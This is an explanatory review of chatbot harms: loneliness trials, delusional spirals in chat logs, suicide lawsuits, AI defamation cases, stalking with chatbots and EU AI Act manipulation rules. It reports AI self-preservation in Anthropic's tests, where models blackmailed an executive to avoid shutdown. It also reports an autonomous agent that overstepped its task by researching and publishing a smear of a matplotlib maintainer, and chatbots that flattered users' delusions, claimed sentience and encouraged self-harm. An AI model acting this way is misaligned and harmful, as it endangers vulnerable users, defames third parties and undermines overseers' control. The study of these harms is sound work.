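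*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

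The most widely discussed result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this is only a correlation. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots at least as much as chatbot use makes them lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of chatbot users in which 90% were lonely, far more than among comparable students. The trial also compared chatbots only with other chatbots, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than using none.

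*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower wellbeing, and links this to less contact with other people. If time with a chatbot replaces time with friends, the effect might take longer than four weeks to appear. But someone who is already withdrawing from friends may turn to an AI companion. Only an experiment that changed how much heavy users talked to their chatbots could separate the two explanations. It would also show whether a company that depends on its heaviest users is making them lonelier or profiting from loneliness they already had.

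## Can long conversations with a chatbot worsen delusions or lead to self-harm?

Chat logs, hospital records and lawsuits describe people whose delusions grew over weeks or months of talking to a chatbot, and some who harmed themselves. The logs show chatbots repeatedly encouraging delusions. Nobody has a good estimate of how many of these people would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

A delusion is a belief someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Journalists often write about "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 review, points out that this is not an established diagnosis.

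### How a conversation could feed a delusion

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that a user and a chatbot can strengthen a false belief by passing it back and forth. The title refers to a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

Suppose the retired woman notices that a neighbour's car often leaves just after hers, and asks a chatbot whether someone could be following her. A sycophantic model tells her that her suspicion makes sense. It may also add to the suspicion, for example by suggesting that the neighbour is working with somebody else. Because the reply is fluent and confident, she takes it for an independent second opinion, although it mostly restates what she already suspected.

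In her next message, she writes about the surveillance as a fact, and the model's reply starts from this stronger claim. If the chatbot saves a memory about the neighbour, the idea can reappear in a new conversation the following week. She may also start discussing it with the chatbot instead of her sister, who doubts the idea and is the person most likely to notice that something is wrong.

Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be higher for people with some existing conditions. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, and people with social anxiety may prefer a companion who can't reject them. Believing the chatbot is conscious might also make someone easier to influence, but the evidence is limited. In one study they cite, people's beliefs shifted more when they considered the chatbot intelligent, whether or not they thought it was conscious.

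The researchers tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a person worried about an incident at work, and another played the chatbot. Over ten turns, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. However, the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that the model adapts to a paranoid user, but because no people took part, it does not show that a real user would adapt to the model.

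### What the chat logs contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 4,761 real conversations. The logs came from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. The researchers reached many of them through a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

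A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Common themes were pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and the belief that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots implied or claimed that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic in any way, more than 70% and more than 80%. Both figures count messages that only summarised what the user had said, as a good listener also does.

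Some users worked to carry a delusion from one conversation to the next. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, pasted the text into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that this had built a "symbolic consciousness".

Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after one in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to turn it towards romance.

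The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. (The paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17% in one passage, probably a mix-up with the rate of discouragement.) These percentages are rough because they are based on few messages from few people.

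Moore and colleagues left out logs without evidence of delusions, so their study can't show how often chatbot conversations become delusional.

### Who influences whom?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same collection of messages to ask whether the chatbots led the users or merely followed them. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion:

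log-odds = baseline + b₁ · (influence of the other side) + b₂ · (influence of the speaker's own earlier messages)

Each delusional message adds to an influence that then fades at a steady rate. The half-life below is the number of turns it takes for that influence to lose half its strength.

| Influence | Strength (b) | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
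| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

An effect with a strength of 1.25 initially multiplies the odds of a user writing a delusional message by about 3.5. For an average user in this group, that would raise the chance from about 5% to 15%. Users had a far stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but the chatbot's effect lasted longer.

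When influences were added up over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. Once the chatbot had endorsed an idea, it tended to keep repeating it. Starting a new conversation should interrupt this, unless a saved memory or pasted text brings the idea back.

The model fitted the data much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that the chatbots were not only echoing their users, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove cause. One message may help predict the next because something else, such as a developing manic episode, is driving both.

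The labelling may also have exaggerated the link. The language model that judged each message also read the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. For about a third of the user messages it flagged as delusional, most human raters disagreed. A controlled experiment would avoid these problems, but researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions.

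### How common are these conversations?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The news site Platformer converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on the about 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
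|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first number, 560,000, is 800 million multiplied by 0.0007. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT harmed that many people, because many people have psychosis or mania for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of them use ChatGPT. The estimate covers what users wrote and doesn't measure whether ChatGPT's replies helped them, made them worse or had no effect. Adding the three rows together would count some people more than once.

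Some of the 560,000 may not have been ill. OpenAI warns that a system looking for something rare will produce false alarms. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detected four in five of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 of the other users, that would add about 240,000 people and bring the total to 560,000. More than two in five of those flagged would be mistakes, and the system would have missed 80,000 real cases. The error rates in this example are invented, as OpenAI has not published the real ones.

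More people would be affected over a year than in any one week, because different people go through a crisis at different times. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes changes meant to detect risk that builds gradually, but gives no new estimates of how many users are in distress.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's researchers, examined Claude's replies as well as its users. The researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it over a week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", which they define as a person having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really her own, or acting in conflict with her values.

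About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In summaries of such conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against the user, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "smoking gun". In others, it assured people that they were prophets or divine beings. Claude more often validated users' existing beliefs than invented new ones, and most of the patterns escalated over the conversation.

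The severe category also includes conversations in which Claude gave fabricated information, so the 0.076% is not a rate of delusion. Sharma and colleagues separately looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a minimum, because people may act on a false belief without telling the chatbot.

Both figures count conversations, not people, so one person with a persistent delusion could account for dozens. Someone whose belief develops gradually over many short chats might not appear in the severe category. Reporting the figures to decimal places also overstates the classifier's precision. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

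Other kinds of disempowerment were less dramatic. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Users tended to like these conversations, as they had liked GPT-4o's flattery. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up clicks than average. Such chats also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect a change in who was sending feedback.

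### What patients' records add

Clinicians can sometimes judge whether a belief is a delusion and whether the patient was ill before. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for notes from December 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned AI, and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. In 28 cases, or 0.013% of all 215,712 people, the notes described chatbot use that had worsened psychosis.

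Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with only three of 17 patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use, such as looking for recipes. People may therefore be especially vulnerable in the early phase of psychosis. Age probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two groups had similar median ages (27.5 and 29). But clinicians may ask more about a patient's recent life, including chatbot use, when the illness is new, which could also explain the difference.

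People may already have been unwell before a first episode of psychosis. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. They based these judgements on clinical notes and used categories that nobody has yet validated.

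Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and, according to Moore and colleagues, identified 38 for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That is about 0.07%, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish figure covers more kinds of harm. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that worsened delusions were the most common, along with possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

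Both hospital studies probably miss many cases, since a chatbot appears in the records only if the patient mentions it and a clinician writes it down. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the resemblance means little. Their figure is the share of patients over more than three years whose clinicians recorded that a chatbot had made their symptoms worse, while OpenAI estimated the share of users who seem unwell in one week, whatever the reason.

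People who never see a psychiatrist may still report harm in a survey. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 such reports, and raters found delusions in 102 of them. The most common were grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, followed by beliefs about persecution. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 59 of the 185 reports. About a third mentioned an earlier mental illness, but the rest may include people who had one and didn't say so. Only eight reports described a recovery.

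### Cases in court

Lawsuits give the most detailed accounts of individual deaths, but each complaint contains only the plaintiff's version of events. A judge's decision to let a case continue doesn't establish that its claims are true.

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.ai in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot character that presented itself as a romantic partner, and that in their last exchange the character had urged him to come to it. The company disputed liability and argued that the law protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

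Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

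Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, since chatbots in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied pointed some suicidal users towards help and encouraged others to harm themselves. Repeated referrals to a helpline are therefore weak evidence that the rest of a long conversation was safe.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* admits some failures in general terms, but not in connection with any particular death. It says that the company's filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was. It also says that the company is working to make its safeguards stay reliable in long conversations.

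Complaints filed in 2026 concern delusions as well as suicide, and the claims described here are all allegations. Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports on a lawsuit over the death of an Alabama woman who took her own life in 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT stoked her religious delusions with reassurances like the one in the headline. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another suit, in which a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT drew him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

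### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

A chatbot could start an illness, or it could harm someone who is already ill by making the illness worse or delaying treatment. Each would need different evidence. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had a manic episode brought on by drugs. The chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His doctors considered it one factor among several, not the main cause. In his case, the chatbot seems more likely to have worsened the illness or delayed treatment than to have started the illness.

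People at risk of psychosis also use chatbots more heavily, so heavy use would be linked to psychosis risk even if chatbots had no effect on it. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed young American adults. People at elevated and low risk were about equally likely to have tried a chatbot, but among those who had, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to regard a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

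Buck and Maheux questioned participants only once, in July 2025, so their survey can't show whether chatbot use or psychosis risk came first. They also measured risk with a screening questionnaire, and people with high scores will not necessarily develop psychosis.

A delusion about ChatGPT is not good evidence that ChatGPT caused it, because delusions have long involved the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. In the Vanderbilt records, 28 patients had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, the same as the number whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened.

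Unlike the machine in those delusions, a chatbot answers, and its answers are often bad. In March 2026, Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reported a study in which every version of ChatGPT tested gave some inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic statements. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. They also found that 24 of their 28 cases were documented after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. But those last two years made up more than half of the study period, and chatbot use grew quickly throughout it.

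Even if a reply was clearly bad, a better one might not have changed what happened. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting people's delusions often fails to change their minds. The chatbot's effect should be judged against what the person would otherwise have done, which might be calling a friend, joining an online forum that shares the delusion, or lying awake alone. None of the chat logs, hospital records or lawsuits includes a comparison group of similar people who didn't have a chatbot.

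Chatbots also appear to help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list. That chatbot was built for treatment, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT or Character.ai, and it doesn't show that a chatbot works as well as a therapist. But for someone who can't get an appointment for months, waiting may be the realistic alternative.

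Dohnány and colleagues cite studies in which some users of ordinary chatbots said the conversations reduced their suicidal thoughts. Talking about such thoughts can help, and in chat logs from people who had come to harm, chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in reply to about two-thirds of the messages about suicide or self-harm. When a conversation helps prevent a death, there is no lawsuit and usually no medical record, so counting cases of harm can't show whether chatbots increase or reduce suicide overall. Those cases can still show that particular replies were dangerous, and companies can try to prevent such replies while keeping the supportive ones.

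Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. AI companies could learn something sooner by releasing a new model to a randomly chosen group of users first and checking whether signs of psychosis or suicidal planning become less common in that group. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by about 65%, but it did not report whether the users' mental health had improved.

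## How can a model harm someone who never uses it?

People who have never used a chatbot can still lose work because of one. Chatbots and search summaries have attributed invented crimes to real people. Stalkers have used chatbots against their victims, and in February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a man who had rejected its code. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and victims' accounts, so it shows how these harms happen much more clearly than how common they are.

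### How a model comes to accuse someone

A language model generates likely text without checking facts, so it can write a confident-sounding biography of someone even if its training data contained nothing about them.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children. Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results* notes that the story was completely false but included real details, such as the city where he was born. The privacy organisation noyb took up his case and, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, found no basis for the story in newspaper archives or other sources. ChatGPT may have produced it because little had appeared online about Holmen, and unknown people who do appear in the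 news are often there because of a crime. The correct details make such a story more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognises them has a reason to believe the rest.

A model can make false claims about someone when it is asked to summarise a document it can't read. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about, and gave it a link that it couldn't open. ChatGPT produced a summary anyway, in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, an American radio host with no connection to the real lawsuit, of fraud and embezzlement.

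In other cases the crime is real but the model attaches it to the wrong person. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a long-serving court reporter whom a chatbot presented as the criminal in cases he had covered. Search Engine Journal reports that an Australian mayor threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, which he had in fact helped to expose. Both men's names appeared in many articles about crimes, and the model confused their roles with those of the criminals.

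James Keene may be another example. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. That description fits Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI. Their story became a television series, so the two names often appear together.

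A model that searches the web before answering should make fewer such errors, since it no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. But it can still misread or wrongly combine what it finds, and the links beside the answer make the mistake look well supported. Keene says that one AI Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had received a life sentence, although the article contained no such claim. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) reports that an AI Overview falsely identified the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, which led to a concert being cancelled.

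### What happened in court

Defamation means communicating a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in apparently the first such case about a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. ChatGPT warned users that it made mistakes, and Riehl admitted that he hadn't believed the summary, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Walters was also a public figure, and in the United States public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded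 whether it was true. He could not meet this standard, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025).

The first part of that reasoning depends on the reader being unusually well informed. Riehl was writing about the lawsuit and could check the summary. Customers of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, had less reason to doubt what they read.

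In late 2024, Wolf River noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the customers had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Google's search box also suggested the settlement when someone typed the company's name. Wolf River's managers tried Google's correction tools without success and sued Google in March 2025.

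The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had assured them that the claims were false. Wolf River, the business suing Google, says that none of the sources Google cited contained the accusation. By its own estimates, the company lost $24.7 million in 2024 and suffered total damages of between $110 million and $210 million. The specific cancellations described in the blog come to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

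According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Wolf River's defamation case against Google is considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business. In January 2026, a federal judge returned the case to the Minnesota state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge didn't address whether Google had defamed anyone.

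Google's argument in Keene's case resembles OpenAI's defence against Walters. According to *Google* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's, Google told the court that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of their disclaimers. If Wolf River can prove the reason for its cancelled contracts, they are evidence that some users do. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of Keene's suit to continue. Keene filed an amended complaint in October, alleging that the false statements had continued until at least late September.

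The American activist Robby Starbuck can also proceed with his case against Google, after a Delaware judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). His complaint lists 22 false outputs between August and October 2025, including claims that he had shot a man in the leg and had abused an ex-wife who does not exist. The judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true at this stage, and Google assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the decision settles neither point.

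Starbuck says that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this admission is unreliable, since he argues in most of the complaint that the same AI makes things up about him. Google is probably right, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of its conversations with other people and can easily make up a number, even a precise one.

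Google has lost outright in at least one court, in Munich, which ruled for two publishing companies in 2026 after an AI Overview linked them to fraudulent schemes. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the court treated the summary as Google's own speech, unlike an ordinary list of links. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the sources, because the sources didn't support the claims. Google faces fines of up to $285,000 if it repeats the statements, and it plans to appeal.

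Holmen relied on data protection law instead. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) to the Norwegian data protection authority argues that OpenAI broke the European rule that personal data must be accurate, so noyb doesn't have to show that anyone believed the story. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead on the case, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American defamation suits over AI in two years. That count is a poor guide to the number of people affected, since people have to discover the false statement and be able to afford a lawyer before they can sue.

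### Harassment with a chatbot's help

Nobody appears to have set out to harm the victim in those cases, but a stalker does intend harm, and a chatbot can write his messages, help him find out about his victim or impersonate her.

James Florence, a Massachusetts man, agreed in January 2025 to plead guilty to stalking a university professor online for years. According to court documents, he gave chatbots her name, home address and other personal details and had them impersonate her in sexual conversations with strangers. The bots invited some of these strangers to her home. Stalkers have long posted fake advertisements in their victims' names, but they had to answer the replies themselves. A chatbot can impersonate the victim to many strangers at once without the stalker taking part in the conversations.

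A chatbot can also encourage a stalker. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Brett Dadig with stalking and threatening more than ten women. According to the indictment, he treated ChatGPT as a therapist and best friend, and took encouragement from it to continue the podcast on which he talked about the women. These are allegations, and he might have behaved the same way without a chatbot. But they are consistent with the experiments on sycophancy, in which people became more certain they were right after a chatbot took their side in a conflict. If ChatGPT had the same effect on Dadig, the women would have suffered the consequences, though the experiments measured only the effect on users.

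No one has a reliable count of such cases. Court papers mention a chatbot only if investigators find the conversations or the defendant talks about them, and many stalking victims never go to the police. Sexual images made without consent are probably a much more common form of abuse, but they come mainly from image generators.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser and often without anyone approving each step. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected it because the project requires a human to understand and take part in every contribution. He had also set the task aside for beginners to learn on.

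As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. It had searched his past work for evidence of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. The roughly 1,100-word post presented invented details as facts and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The agent later apologised but didn't take the post down.

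About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its post. The magazine Ars Technica then covered the incident in an article that attributed quotations to him that he had never written. He had blocked AI programs from reading his blog, and he suspects that a chatbot made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. If so, this was the same kind of failure as in the Walters case. The magazine admitted that the quotations came from an AI tool and retracted the article.

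The agent's public activity continued day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was running autonomously, but the record can't show whether a person sent it a message during those eight hours.

Someone claiming to be the agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. This person called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work and to handle replies without asking. When the agent reported negative reactions to the post, the operator told it only to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack.

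The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" with strong opinions, and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The file contained no instruction to attack people, and one rule prohibited being obnoxious. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of these lines itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

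These are one well-informed person's guesses, and much of the evidence comes from an operator with an obvious interest in denying responsibility. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. But by the operator's own account, he or she gave a combative program a blog and stopped supervising it, which made an attack on somebody foreseeable, whether or not anyone wanted one.

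### Threats in a test

Shambaugh compares his experience to tests that Anthropic published in 2025, in which models controlled a fictional firm's email account. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many models, including some from other companies, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did this in 96% of runs.

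The executive was fictional, and Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic called such scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, and says its models from late 2025 onwards no longer resorted to blackmail in this test. But the scenario is now well known and newer models often recognise when they are being tested, so good results don't guarantee the same behaviour with a real inbox.

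The agent that attacked Shambaugh used material that was already public and didn't threaten to reveal a secret unless he changed his mind, so the attack wasn't blackmail. But as in the blackmail tests, a person stood in the way of a model's task and the model used information about that person against them. The tests show that models can do this when a scenario pushes them towards it, and the Shambaugh case suggests that an ordinary, badly supervised set-up may be enough.

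### Finding out and getting a correction

When a chatbot makes false claims about someone who doesn't use it, that person has no settings to change, unlike a user, who can tell a flattering chatbot to be blunter, delete what it remembers or stop using it.

The retired woman may not know that a chatbot has falsely said she has a fraud conviction, because a neighbour who reads the claim may avoid her without saying why. Holmen found out because he asked about himself, and Wolf River found out because customers told it why they were leaving. Asking the model is not a reliable check, because its answer can change with the wording of the question or from one day to another.

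Shambaugh found out quickly and was unusually well placed to respond. He already knew that the author was an AI agent and not an obsessive person who might come to his house. He had removed his personal details from commercial databases and had time to publish his own account the same day. He doubts that the next thousand victims will be as well prepared.

Complaining to the company doesn't always work. Starbuck says he first alerted Google publicly in December 2023, and an employee wrote to him that day. Two months later she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawsuit covers outputs that began two days after Google received his second legal letter, in August 2025. According to ASIS International (2026), Google did not correct the summaries in the Munich case even after a formal demand from the publishers.

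Even a willing company may find it hard to correct a model, because the false statement isn't stored as an entry that someone can edit. According to heise online, when noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but could not correct the information. Blocking a name can also hide accurate information about the person, or about other people with the same name. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Web search may have changed what ChatGPT writes without removing whatever in the model produced the story.

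A correction by one company also doesn't fix the others' models. The retired woman would have to ask each chatbot about herself and complain to each provider, and nobody can take back the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. If the false claim has reached a web page, chatbots that search the web may find and repeat it. Shambaugh worries that a future employer will ask ChatGPT to review his application, and that it will find the agent's post and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite.

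## Who is legally responsible when a person is harmed?

When a chatbot harms someone, regulators and victims usually go after the company that makes or offers it. The European Union bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people, but the investigations its regulators are preparing against two leading AI companies concern hacking. In the United States, victims and state governments mostly rely on older laws about defective products, carelessness and misleading advertising. The best-known American cases over suicides and delusions have ended in settlements or are still pending, so the main legal questions remain open.

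### What the EU's AI Act bans

Two bans in the AI Act, both in force since 2 February 2025, deal with manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) concerns the techniques a system uses, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the weaknesses it exploits. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets the bans in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

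Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. A company or person puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to. It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
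4. Her decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the decision and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a fifth condition and calls the overall threshold high.

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, such as by flashing an image too quickly to notice. A chatbot that only writes text is more likely to use manipulative techniques, which exploit biases or weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice, or deceptive ones, which present false or misleading information.

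The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite its use of the word "purposefully". The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate from its training data, or because human raters rewarded manipulation. A company can escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. Invented facts may also fall outside the ban if the company has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

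Influence must be more than minor to count as material distortion. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, and they don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour has already changed. If the system tailors its messages closely to one person, regulators can consider the effect on that person instead.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The law sets no minimum financial loss. Regulators look at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They can act before anyone loses money if significant harm is reasonably likely.

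Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. A breach also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, and heavy debt may too. Loneliness doesn't count because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

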